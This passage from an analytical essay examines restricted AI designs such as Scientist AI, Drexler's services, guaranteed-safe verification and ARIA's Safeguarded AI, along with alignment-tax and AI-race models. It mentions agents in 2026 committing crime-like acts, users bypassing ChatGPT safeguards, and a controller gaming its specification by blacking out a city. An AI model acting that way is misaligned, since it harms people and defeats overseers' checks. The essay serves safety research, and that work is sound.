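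Bengio and colleagues accept much of this. Their 2025 paper warns that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal and carrying out the answers. They propose a guardrail against this but add that technical measures alone can't prevent it. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* points out that the guarantee holds for the Predictor on its own, and that the people who run it must commit to keeping it that way. LawZero is now researching agentic extensions, so it too expects people to want systems that act.

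### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, proposed getting the benefits of very advanced AI from many separate services. These services could act, but each would do a bounded task with limited time and resources, deliver its result and stop. One might translate a document and another might design a bridge, while others would test the designs or develop new services.

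On this view, no single system needs long-term goals or wide knowledge of the world. An engineer could have one service design a bridge and an independent one check the design for faults. The design service's task would end once the design was done, so its goal would not depend on what later happened to the bridge. People would lose some convenience, since somebody would have to divide the work and pass results along, but Drexler did not estimate how much.

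Drexler's limits are closer to Linux's checks on eBPF programs than to MYCIN's rules. A service could reason in any way, provided it stayed within its task and budget. But the proposal does not stop anyone from connecting services into a general agent, and Drexler did not claim it would. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later post in which he says that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

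### Gwern's case that tools lose to agents

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued in 2016 that people would not stay with systems that only advise. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, was answering Holden Karnofsky, who had suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which ranks routes and leaves the driving to the user. The argument runs as follows:

1. People want results. A driver wants to arrive, and good directions are only a substitute for that.
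2. A person who approves every action limits the speed of the whole process. If approval takes half the time, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed.
3. The person's checks become less useful as the machine improves. In chess matches where people play with computer help, human choices at first improved the result. By about 2007, games increasingly turned on human mistakes.
4. Acting also makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose its own data, experiments and amount of computation learns more efficiently than one that takes whatever it gets.
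5. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer. So, given enough experience to learn when action is unhelpful, it should do at least as well as a tool.

The second step becomes more important as machines get faster. Suppose a person takes 10 minutes to review a report written by a machine. If writing takes 90 minutes, review is 10% of the total time. If writing takes one minute, review is 91% of the total, and removing the reviewer makes the process 11 times faster.

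The last step of the argument is weaker than it appears. A general-purpose programming language can do everything that the database language SQL can, yet companies still use SQL. More options help only if the user trusts the system to choose well among them. For example, an email assistant that cannot send messages gives the user more assurance than one that can but chooses not to.

The fourth step defines action very broadly, including deciding which part of an input to process and which examples to learn from. A designer could allow both and still forbid the system from making payments. A model may also get most of its intelligence from learning to predict a fixed body of text, and much less from learning to act. In that case, tools would be specialised parts of a larger system rather than competitors to it.

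Many designs are also possible between giving advice and acting with full autonomy. High-speed trading programs act without human approval, but only within tight limits, and a fixed-program agent acts only as its program allows. Spreadsheets have remained passive for decades, and people still use them.

By 2026, events had largely confirmed the economic half of Gwern's argument. Taylor and colleagues report that developers increasingly deploy leading models as agents, on long tasks with growing autonomy. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, attributes this to business incentives and user demand. Serious failures have not reversed the trend. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes incidents in 2026 in which agents did things that would be crimes if a person did them. Gwern had expected fear of such events to slow adoption without removing the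 economic pressure to use agents.

The evidence on the intelligence half of Gwern's argument is mixed. As he would predict, developers now use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to make models better at mathematics and programming. But OpenAI's November study found that models that reason better without written steps also tend to predict text better, a skill they learn from a fixed body of text.

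Tools have not disappeared either. The same model can answer a question in one window and run as an agent in another, with perhaps only a few permissions different. This makes a tool easy to build and just as easy to turn into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the tool itself may recommend this change. If someone asks for the best plan to achieve a goal, and the AI is their most capable resource, a good plan may well be to let the AI carry it out.

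### What the design enforces

A restriction is more dependable if it holds regardless of what the model learns. Most of these proposals guarantee one property by design but rely on training or the system's operators for a more important one.

| Restriction | What the design enforces | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse weights | Most weights are zero | Whether people can understand the circuits that remain |
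| Named concepts | Predictions pass through the concept layer, apart from any bypass | Whether each score means what its label says |
| Written reasoning | Results from the top layer return only as tokens | How much the model works out before it writes, and whether the text reflects it |
| Fixed list of answers | No other answer can come out | Whether the chosen answer is true |
| Scientist AI | The Predictor only gives probabilities | Whether it has hidden goals, and whether anyone connects it to tools |
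| Drexler's services | Each service has a limited task and budget | Whether anyone combines the services into an agent |

Written reasoning is the least secure of these restrictions, because its usefulness for safety was largely an accident. Models wrote out long calculations because they could not fit them into a fixed number of layers. Technical limits also forced much of MYCIN's narrowness on its builders. Such restrictions tend to disappear when engineers overcome the limits, unless somebody decides to keep them and accepts the disadvantages.

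Some people at the leading companies want to keep this limit. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned against a race into "unmonitorability". Pachocki also co-wrote a 2025 paper that asked developers to test how well people can monitor their models and to publish the results. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers report such results to the EU's AI Office. These reports can reveal that a model has stopped showing its reasoning, but they can't reverse the change.

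## Whether writing specifications repeats the knowledge-acquisition problem

Scientist AI's guardrail withholds an answer that is too likely to cause specified harms, so somebody has to specify the harms. Any design that checks an AI system against a formal rule likewise needs somebody to write the rule. If people must write these rules by hand and keep them current, AI safety could face the same bottleneck that made XCON expensive.

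### The guaranteed-safe design

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of designs that rely heavily on such rules. They argue that testing is not enough for AI systems in safety-critical roles, because testers can miss a serious failure that an adversary later finds. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, for example, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to provide a quantitative guarantee instead, using three components:

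- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A **safety specification** states formally which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** produces checkable evidence that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right.

The AI system can be a neural network that nobody understands. The design restricts which of its outputs may take effect, much as Linux restricts which eBPF programs may run.

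In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann proposes using this approach to balance an electricity grid, among other uses. The document is the May 2026 thesis of a programme Ammann directs at ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Suppose an AI system controls a grid's large batteries and can also disconnect customers. The grid should run at 50 hertz (cycles of alternating current per second), and the frequency drops when generators supply less power than customers use.

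| Component | What goes in | What comes out | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | The state of the grid and a proposed action | The states that could follow | What is connected, how it behaves and what can fail |
| Safety specification | A predicted series of states | Acceptable or unacceptable | The limits, and how much risk of breaking them is tolerable |
| Verifier | The controller, the world model and the specification | A proof, a bound on the probability of a violation, or no guarantee | A proof checker that they trust |

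To use invented numbers, the world model might assume that each 100 megawatts of lost generation lowers the frequency by 0.08 hertz before the batteries stop the fall, and that no single fault removes more than 600 megawatts. The specification requires the frequency to stay above 49.5 hertz after any single fault. The worst fault lowers it by 6 × 0.08 = 0.48 hertz, from 50 to 49.52, so the verifier can prove that the controller complies.

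Suppose the engineers forgot that many rooftop solar panels switch off when the frequency drops. If this removes another 300 megawatts, the frequency falls by 0.72 hertz, to 49.28. The proof is still correct for the model, but the real grid has broken the limit. Because nobody had listed this failure, the model treated it as impossible. The drug checker made the same mistake when it approved a combination nobody had studied.

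The specification has a gap too, because the controller could comply by blacking out a city, which would reduce demand and so raise the frequency. The engineers would have to add a rule against disconnecting customers, then an exception for emergencies, then a rule to protect hospitals. PUFF's engineers built up their knowledge of lung disease in much the same way, by finding cases that the existing rules got wrong.

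Dalrymple and colleagues do not expect people to write all of this by hand. They suggest that AI systems could generate the world model for experts to audit. AI systems could also write the parts of a specification, and people could audit each part. Human knowledge would still enter the system, but mostly through review.

### Objections and replies

Critics object that a proof applies to a mathematical model, and the world may differ from that model. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, for example, used formal verification on the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The verification ruled out certain design errors, but no proof covered the landing itself or even a defective transistor in the computer.

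Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. It can also allow for its own errors. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that the controller complies for *n* steps, then

P(the controller complies in reality) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose the grid controller makes one decision a minute and ε is one in a million. The guarantee is then at least 99.86% for a day, but only 59% for a year. Supporters of the design therefore suggest verifying a system for a short period and switching to a simpler backup if nobody can renew the guarantee. Over a year, however, daily renewal helps only if somebody corrects the model along the way. Somebody also has to estimate how often the model is wrong, because the proof doesn't supply ε. That estimate would not have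 included the forgotten solar panels.

Another objection is that the most worrying threats are too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a system to screen orders for synthetic DNA and reject dangerous sequences. Critics argue that predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating it inside a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of this kind covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell.

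Supporters answer that safety requires a *sound overapproximation* rather than exact predictions. Such a model may include things that could never happen but leaves out nothing that could. To rule out infection, software could check whether any of a virus's proteins might let it enter a human cell, and reject every sequence where the answer is yes or unclear. This would also block some useful gene therapies.

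That is a good answer for infection by this route. But the specification Dalrymple and colleagues propose also covers toxic chemicals and other substances that damage health, and each kind of harm would need its own model. The model is sound only if its builders have thought of every route to harm, which is the kind of completeness that Reiter's closed-world assumption required.

Critics also point out that nobody can measure the starting conditions in enough detail. A grid operator doesn't know which appliances are switched on in every home, and a biologist can't record the state of every cell in a body. The reply is that a model can use a range instead of an exact value. If total demand is certain to be between 28 and 32 gigawatts, a proof that covers the whole range holds whatever the exact figure. This works well for a grid, where operators have long records of demand. It is harder for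 human behaviour, which Dalrymple and colleagues would represent as a set of possible actions that the verifier must all consider. Few controllers will pass if the set includes everything a person could do, because that includes sabotage, but leaving sabotage out means somebody has assumed it will not happen.

A more ambitious option is to build world models from the laws of physics. Some supporters emphasise that these laws already describe almost everything that happens on Earth. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this approach possible but warn that it would take an immense amount of computation. Physics also would not supply all the missing knowledge. An engineer can use it to understand how a solar panel works, but not to find out how many panels people installed last year or how the manufacturer programmed them to respond to a drop in frequency.

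Even a perfect proof may not apply to the machine actually in use. A buyer cannot easily tell whether a DNA synthesiser matches the design in its safety proof, or whether a company's online chatbot is the one it verified. Supporters suggest digital signatures and hardware that reveals tampering. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems.

The two sides disagree more about the original ambitions than about practical uses. Critics mostly attack the hope of proving that AI will never help to make a bioweapon or spread misinformation. Supporters now mostly defend uses such as power grids and supply chains, and some say the design does not suit chatbots because natural language is too open-ended. Supporters also prefer to design new systems to be verifiable, which is easier than verifying existing ones. The objections show that the guarantee for a power grid is conditional, but a conditional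 guarantee is still much better than none. The critics have the stronger case on harm in general, because nobody has shown how to list everything the model must include.

### Proofs are cheap when people agree on the statement

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that proving even fairly simple properties of software took highly specialised labour. They hoped AI would take over much of this work, and it has begun to. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof first appeared as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

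People can trust the result without reading 17 million lines if they trust the proof checker, which Dalrymple and colleagues say can be as short as a few hundred lines of code, and confirm that the formal statement is the right one. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short: every non-trivial zero of the zeta function has real part ½. Mathematicians agreed on its meaning long ago, without having a proof.

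"The system never harms anyone" has no agreed formal statement. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that whether a piece of advice is harmful can depend on a great many facts about the world, and that people disagree about borderline cases. A designer could replace harm with something easier to measure, but that measure may stop tracking harm once a capable system starts optimising for it. The controller that protects the frequency by blacking out a city is an example of this problem, which is known as Goodhart's law.

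Narrower rules are easier to state. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Much of the specification could be a list of sequences. Experts could agree on many of the entries, but the list would not protect against a pathogen missing from it.

AI can help with the specification as well as the proof. If engineers ask a current language model what could go wrong with a grid controller, its answer will probably include hospitals and may well include solar panels. Cyc's staff spent decades writing down this kind of everyday knowledge, and engineers no longer have to. But the model must also translate this knowledge into formal statements that express it correctly.

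### How accurately models translate

The review by Dantas and colleagues calls specification the bottleneck in making AI agents safe. Its main evidence is that only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. These figures come from a test published in July 2024 and are badly out of date.

In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) asked models to translate descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. The problems came from three toy worlds, in which robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms, or paint floor tiles. In one problem, the goal is to turn each of two towers of blocks upside down. There are many correct ways to write such a goal, so Zuo and colleagues built a program that converts two PDDL problems into graphs and determines whether they are equivalent.

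The lower figure, 24.8%, is for OpenAI's GPT-4o without special training. The higher one is for Gemma 2 27B, a Google model that Zuo and colleagues trained on the task. GPT-4o's mistakes were hard to notice because 94.4% of its translations were valid problems that a planning program could solve, so in about 70% of cases the planner would have found a working plan for the wrong problem. But many of the errors were in format. The models often assigned types to objects in worlds that did not use types, and accuracy was much higher when the comparison ignored this.

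Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, gave newer models 300 of the same test problems.

| Model | Year of test | Translations that kept the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 24.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B, trained on the task | 2024 | 34.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2026 | 58.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 | 79.7% |

The 2026 sample has equal numbers of problems from each world, so the two years are not exactly comparable. Vaccarino and colleagues found that the English description did not match the official formal answer in 58 of the 300 problems, so Sonnet's score understates its accuracy. Sonnet translated 239 of the other 242 problems correctly, or almost 99%.

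The faulty problems came from errors in how the benchmark produced its English text, which affected 3,086 of its 6,172 floor-tile problems. Nobody had documented these errors in the two years since the benchmark appeared, although its purpose was to test whether formal statements matched their descriptions.

Planetarium is also an easy test in one important way because, as *PDDLCoder* (2026) points out, it assumes fixed domains. The model receives a complete description of the possible actions and their effects. For the grid controller, this would be like receiving the world model and having to write only the current situation and the goal.

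Models do less well on some harder translations. Vaccarino and colleagues also tested them on constraint problems, where the solution must satisfy a set of requirements, such as a timetable without clashes. Sonnet's formal versions led to the right answer for 40.4% of the problems in one collection and 61.6% in another. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures will probably rise too. Writing a formal version of a clear description already takes far less work than it did for McDermott or the builders of MYCIN, who had to work out each rule themselves.

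### Who checks the translation

Vaccarino and colleagues tested whether models can check the specifications they write by asking each model to review its own work and correct any errors. Across five benchmarks and four models, the reviews damaged 11.8% of the specifications that had been correct, and they spoiled more specifications than they repaired. On the Planetarium problems, Sonnet's accuracy fell from 79.7% to 70.3%.

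Asking the same model several times doesn't help much either. When Sonnet tried 500 difficult logic problems three times each, its answers differed on only seven problems, although about 23% of its answers were wrong. A vote among copies of the model would therefore have kept most of the errors.

Vaccarino and colleagues got better results by combining a language model with ordinary programs they wrote to look for specific faults, such as a description that mentions five objects when the formal version has four. The model tries to fix each fault, and the system keeps the new version only if it passes certain checks and has fewer detected faults. This method damaged only 1.3% of correct specifications and raised Sonnet's scores on the two collections of constraint problems to 57.1% and 79.7%.

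A specification that leaves out a requirement may still run normally, which gives the software nothing to detect. The grid model would run without the solar panels, for example. Expert systems had the same problem, as when MYCIN ran normally but recommended only an antibiotic for cholera.

A similar problem arises when a formal language cannot express what a person wants. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, collected 90 goals from employees of their company, which uses planning software to test video games. Half of the goals could not be expressed in the formal descriptions provided. Six models from 2025 handled 92% to 96% of the goals correctly, but each wrote a formal goal for two to four of the 45 inexpressible ones, which it should have rejected.

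When a user typed the name of a bacterium that was not on MYCIN's list, the program reported the name as unrecognised. A language model may instead produce a well-formed formal goal that differs in meaning from the user's request. Balyo and colleagues reduced this problem by including in their instructions to the model examples of why a goal might be impossible to express. They also note that experts still have to build the formal description of each game and revise it when the game changes significantly.

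### Knowledge elicitation at ARIA

In a thesis for ARIA, Ammann expects AI systems to soon produce proofs in enormous quantities. As they do, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will need to understand and audit carefully. One aim of the programme is therefore to help people put their goals and assumptions into words, including when their knowledge is tacit, incomplete, or spread across several people.

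Writing specifications still involves asking people what they know, much as Feigenbaum's engineers drew tacit knowledge out of experts case by case. ARIA's supply-chain team, for example, has interviewed more than 80 professionals.

The tools for writing specifications should be better than those used to build expert systems. Ammann wants software that shows people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could find situations in which two proposed specifications conflict. For the grid, one version might forbid the frequency from ever dropping below 49.5 hertz, while another allows drops lasting up to ten seconds. The software could show an engineer a fault that causes a five-second drop, and the engineer would decide whether that drop is acceptable. TEIRESIAS also used particular cases to help experts correct MYCIN's rules, but an expert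 had to notice a wrong diagnosis first. An AI system could search through millions of possible faults for the few that need a human decision.

Such a search can only cover what the world model includes. If solar panels in the model never switch themselves off, none of the simulated faults will show the problem. A language model trained on reports of real blackouts might suggest adding this behaviour, but an engineer would still have to find out whether it applies to the panels on this grid.

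Some of the missing information consists of value judgments rather than knowledge. If the controller has to disconnect somebody, no expert can discover who ought to lose power first, because that depends on whose interests matter more. Ammann wants the people affected to be able to deliberate about acceptable risks, and is interested in mathematical methods for combining their preferences. MYCIN's builders could hope that further evidence would settle specialists' disagreements about a prescription, but a disagreement about who should bear a risk may remain however much evidence there is.

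AI has reduced the work of writing specifications much more than the work of validating them. It can find more of the cases that people should consider, but people still have to confirm that the assumptions fit the real system and that the specification reflects what they want.

### Upkeep when the world changes

The rough formula for XCON's upkeep, N × r × c + I, also applies to a formal specification and world model. There, the work per change, c, consists of writing the change and validating it.

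Suppose a grid model has 2,000 assumptions, a quarter of them change each year, and each change takes four hours to write and four to validate. Updating the model then takes 4,000 hours a year. If AI reduced the writing time to zero, this would fall to 2,000 hours. But easier writing encourages people to build more detailed models. With 20,000 assumptions and the same rate of change, validation alone would take 20,000 hours a year, five times the original total.

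Interactions should be much less of a problem than they were for XCON, because a verifier can check whether the whole system still meets the specification after each change. Ammann also wants software that rechecks only what a change affects, so that verification stays fast in very large models.

The rate of change, r, depends on the world. AI does not stop homeowners from installing solar panels or manufacturers from updating their software, but it could help people notice such changes, for example by reading manufacturers' announcements. Ammann and Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend a monitor, which MYCIN lacked, to compare what happens as the system runs with what the model predicts. If demand on a mild evening is far above the predicted range, the monitor can warn the operators and hand control to a backup.

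Monitoring works best for assumptions that everyday events test. The solar panels switch themselves off only when the frequency drops sharply, which may not happen for years. Until then, every observation will be consistent with the faulty model.

How much work it will take to write and maintain specifications in practice is unknown. XCON's maintenance problems became clear only after several years of use, when DEC's products had changed many times. ARIA's programme began in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027, so even its earliest applications will have had little time to go out of date by then.

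## The alignment tax of restriction under competition

Specifications take work to write and maintain, and a system that has to obey one may complete fewer tasks. A company that accepts these drawbacks may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. How serious this problem is depends on how large the drawbacks are and on who suffers when an unrestricted system fails.

### Lost performance, development cost and delay

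Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) divides the alignment tax into three parts. A *performance tax* is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned version of the system. A *development tax* is the money and labour spent on making the system safer, and a *time-to-deployment tax* is the delay before it is ready. A proposal can do well on one and badly on another. In AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness*, for example, training AI systems to have human values rates well on performance and fairly well on cost, but poorly on how soon it would work.

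Leike suggests measuring the performance tax in computing power. Suppose a safer model matches an ordinary one only if it makes two attempts at every task and keeps the better result. It then needs twice the computation, which is a tax of 100%. Making four attempts at one task in ten would add 30%. (Leike gives 40%, which counts the first attempt as an extra one.)

This measure suits a model that safety training has made slightly worse. It suits a restricted architecture less well, because more attempts don't help with a task that the design rules out. If an untrusted invoice is the only source of an account number, SPA will reject every plan to pay it, so the tax is the whole value of the task.

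Leike's rough guess was that developing InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, added 5–20% to the development cost of GPT-3, the model it was built on. Most of this work would have been the same for a model ten times larger, so the tax should be a smaller share of the total cost for larger models. The same saving does not apply to a specification for a power grid, because the work depends on the grid and how often it changes, and a hospital would need a different specification.

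The delay from alignment work can shrink with practice. OpenAI's alignment training took about nine months for GPT-3 but later about three, because the team could reuse data and code. Leike warned that more capable models would eventually need new methods, and then the old ones would save no time.

Leike thought even a 10% performance tax might be too much in a market where customers can easily switch. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with safeguards that also blocked some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards, and more people adopted them. But Leike acknowledged that the products differed in other ways. For example, anyone could download Stable Diffusion, which may better explain its popularity.

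The tax matters less when a system has no competitors. If a developer uses AI for its own alignment research, and that research costs 1% as much as developing the next model, a 1,000% tax raises the cost to only 11%. A system too heavily restricted to sell might therefore still be affordable for internal research.

### When a buyer would choose the restricted system

Suppose a buyer can choose between a restricted and an unrestricted agent at the same price. The buyer should prefer the restricted one only if

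b × L > (p₁ − p₂) × v

Here L is the expected loss per task that the restriction prevents, and b is the share of that loss that the buyer bears. The unrestricted agent completes a share p₁ of its tasks, the restricted one completes p₂, and a completed task is worth v.

SPA completed 53% of its tasks without information-flow rules and 29% with them. If a completed task is worth £10, the rules cost the buyer 0.24 × £10 = £2.40 per task attempted. A buyer who bears the whole loss should accept the rules only if they prevent more than £2.40 of expected loss per task.

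If a successful attack costs £1,000, the rules must prevent at least one per 417 tasks to justify their cost. In SPA's tests, the rules stopped only 4 of 949 attempted attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. At that rate, even if attackers targeted every task, the rules would be worth using only if a successful attack cost more than about £570 on average. If attackers targeted one task in 100, that threshold would rise to about £57,000. The threshold would be lower for attacks that the tests barely covered, such as replacing the account number on an invoice.

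The decision can change when the buyer bears only part of the loss. If an agent leaks customers' records and the customers bear three-quarters of the harm, the rules would have to prevent £9.60 of loss per task before the buyer wanted them. Rules that prevented £5 would be worth more than they cost, but the buyer would still turn them down.

This rule overstates the tax if somebody can finish the rejected tasks. If an employee can do each one by hand for £4, the tax is only 0.24 × £4 = £0.96 per task attempted. The rule also treats a small chance of a huge loss the same as frequent small losses with the same expected cost. A business might pay more than the expected loss to avoid bankruptcy, as people do when they buy insurance.

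The alignment tax grows with the value of the agent's tasks, while the loss that restriction prevents depends largely on what the agent can access. Restriction is therefore easiest to justify for an agent that does routine, low-value work while logged in to valuable accounts.

### Racing a less careful rival

Competition is harsher when the first to finish takes everything. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

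A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. When μ is small, teams have similar capabilities, so a team can easily win by skimping on safety.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But in the 1/*n* of races it would have won anyway, it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

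*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Putting numbers into their formulas gives the following chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
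|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams and more enmity between them make these races more dangerous. Surprisingly, so does information about the teams' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, as does a leading team that knows a rival is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging projects, and favouring lines of research in which skimping on safety brings little advantage.

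The model assumes that every unit of safety requires giving up a unit of capability, so it can't show whether a particular restriction reduces capability. It also assumes that there is one winner, that only the winner's precautions matter, and that no law or agreement constrains the teams. These are poor assumptions for the ordinary market in AI agents, where several companies can share the customers and a company will lose some of its customers if its agent empties their accounts. They fit better if one developer's lead could become permanent.

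The first thesis of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, written in 2024 by programme director David Dalrymple, contains a similar model that addresses restriction directly. Two players each decide whether to use very advanced AI only inside systems with safety guarantees or to follow the mainstream. The restricted path earns 16.9% of the mainstream's economic value for ten years and all of it afterwards. With future value discounted at about 5% a year, the restricted path earns 66% of the mainstream's total value.

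In the model, the chance of an accident is 0.6% on the restricted path and 50% on the mainstream one. A player that restricts alone has a 5% chance of winning the race, and receives a tenth of the full value if it loses to a successful mainstream rival. The table shows a player's expected payoff, where 1 is the value of winning on the mainstream path without an accident.

| | Rival restricts | Rival follows the mainstream |
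|---|---|---|
| Player restricts | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Player follows the mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

If both players restrict, neither gains by switching, because 0.51 is less than 0.66, so an agreement to restrict would hold once both sides trusted it. But neither has a reason to go first, because a player gains nothing by restricting alone while the other follows the mainstream. With the other numbers unchanged, the restricted path could lose almost half of the long-run value before either player gained by breaking the agreement.

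The result depends heavily on the 50% chance of an accident, which Dalrymple chose to express minimal confidence and did not estimate from data. If the chance is below about 34%, each player does better by breaking the agreement. Two governments that accept the rest of the model could still disagree about whether to restrict because one thinks mainstream AI is less dangerous.

### Young's geometric account

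*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) defines the performance tax mathematically. The paper represents a language model's internal state as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that one direction in this space corresponds to safety and others to capabilities, such as reasoning. Safety training moves the point by at most a distance B.

For a single capability, let α be the angle between its direction and the safety direction. The greatest possible gain in safety, ΔS, for a given change in capability, ΔC, is

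ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

If the developer keeps capability exactly as it was, ΔC is 0 and the greatest safety gain is B sin α. When α is 90 degrees, this equals B, so the developer can get all the available safety without losing capability. At 60 or 120 degrees, the developer can get about 87% of it.

Young defines the tax rate as cos² α and describes an angle of 0 degrees as the worst case, in which any gain in safety reduces capability. But at 0 degrees the equation becomes ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together. They conflict only when the angle is more than 90 degrees. Moving as far as possible towards safety raises capability by B/2 at 60 degrees and lowers it by B/2 at 120 degrees, yet the tax rate is 0.25 in both cases. The rate therefore measures how closely safety and a capability are linked, but not whether the link is harmful.

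The theory also distinguishes an alignment tax that larger models can avoid from one they can't. Unrelated features may overlap only because a small model has to fit many features into few dimensions, and a larger model has more room to separate them. But persuading people and manipulating them both depend on understanding what they believe, so a larger model may not separate those skills. Young suggests measuring the tax on each task in models of different sizes to find out which kind it is.

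This account describes small changes to the representations inside one model, so it does not cover architectural restriction. SPA's rules leave its planner's representations unchanged, so their tax under the theory would be zero, even though they block some tasks. A weight-sparse model is a new network, which is too large a change for the theory.

Young also acknowledges that the analysis concerns average cases, whereas many restricted designs are meant to withstand adversaries. The analysis takes the safety direction as given, so it leaves out the work of specifying what safety means. The distinction between avoidable and unavoidable taxes is still a useful analogy for fixed-program agents, because better planners would recover only part of the utility these agents lose.

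### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to test whether a restricted system could compete. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis proposed a "gatekeeper", a version of the guaranteed-safe design in which advanced AI models would do much of the work, including helping experts with the world model and specification and searching for the proof.

Dalrymple wanted to answer two objections about the tax. The first was that training a provably safe system would not be economically competitive, so the programme would train a controller that did better in simulation than controllers without a guarantee. The second was that businesses would adopt mainstream AI instead, so the programme would get an organisation to use a safeguarded system in its operations. The most ambitious hope was to persuade governments that the restricted path could deliver more than 5% of unconstrained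 AI's value along the way and make advanced AI safe to release in less than 15 years. Governments might then agree to follow that path.

In June 2025, ARIA's call for proposals offered £18 million to a single non-profit to do the machine-learning work. The non-profit would help keep powerful AI contained in a secure facility and use it to produce narrower applications with mathematical guarantees. For-profit companies could not apply directly, and applicants had to find at least £3.6 million from other funders.

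ARIA never made the award. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), Dalrymple said that AI had advanced faster than he expected when he designed the programme, and that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had predicted. He now expected that many of the abilities the new organisation was supposed to develop would arrive soon without it. He had also told colleagues that they would probably choose none of the applicants, and ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop.

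ARIA then dropped the next phase of its work on applications such as power grids, but let existing projects finish. It gave another reason for this decision, saying that progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI (AI with both beneficial and dangerous uses) might not become openly available. A gatekeeper around one powerful model gives much less protection if an attacker can use a similar model without one. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, took over as director.

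In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann moved the £18 million to tools for modelling and verification. She also wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would focus on making society more resilient. The programme now aims to verify what AI produces, starting with security software. For example, an AI system might write a firewall and a proof that the firewall meets its specification, and a small, trusted program would check the proof.

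The firewall was Dalrymple's leading example. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet for messages that used to travel along dedicated wires, which gives attackers a way in. There is a precedent for protecting such systems with proofs. In an earlier programme run by DARPA, an American defence research agency, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a helicopter that carries a crew. ARIA now accepts proposals for security software on a rolling basis. The teams it funds will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will try to break each system.

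Competition partly explains this outcome. The original plan needed the developers of the most powerful AI to accept limits on how people used it, and ARIA no longer expects them to agree in time. But ARIA cancelled the work that would have compared restricted systems with unrestricted ones, so nobody measured the alignment tax on a verified grid controller. The reason for cancelling the £18 million award was encouraging in one respect, since models that learn to write specifications and proofs without special funding make the approach cheaper to develop.

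People are also more likely to accept the restriction in the new plan because, as with eBPF, it applies to the finished program and not to whoever wrote it. Someone who buys a firewall wants it to work and has little reason to care how freely the AI that wrote it could reason. If the checker rejects a proof, the AI can try again before anyone depends on the product.

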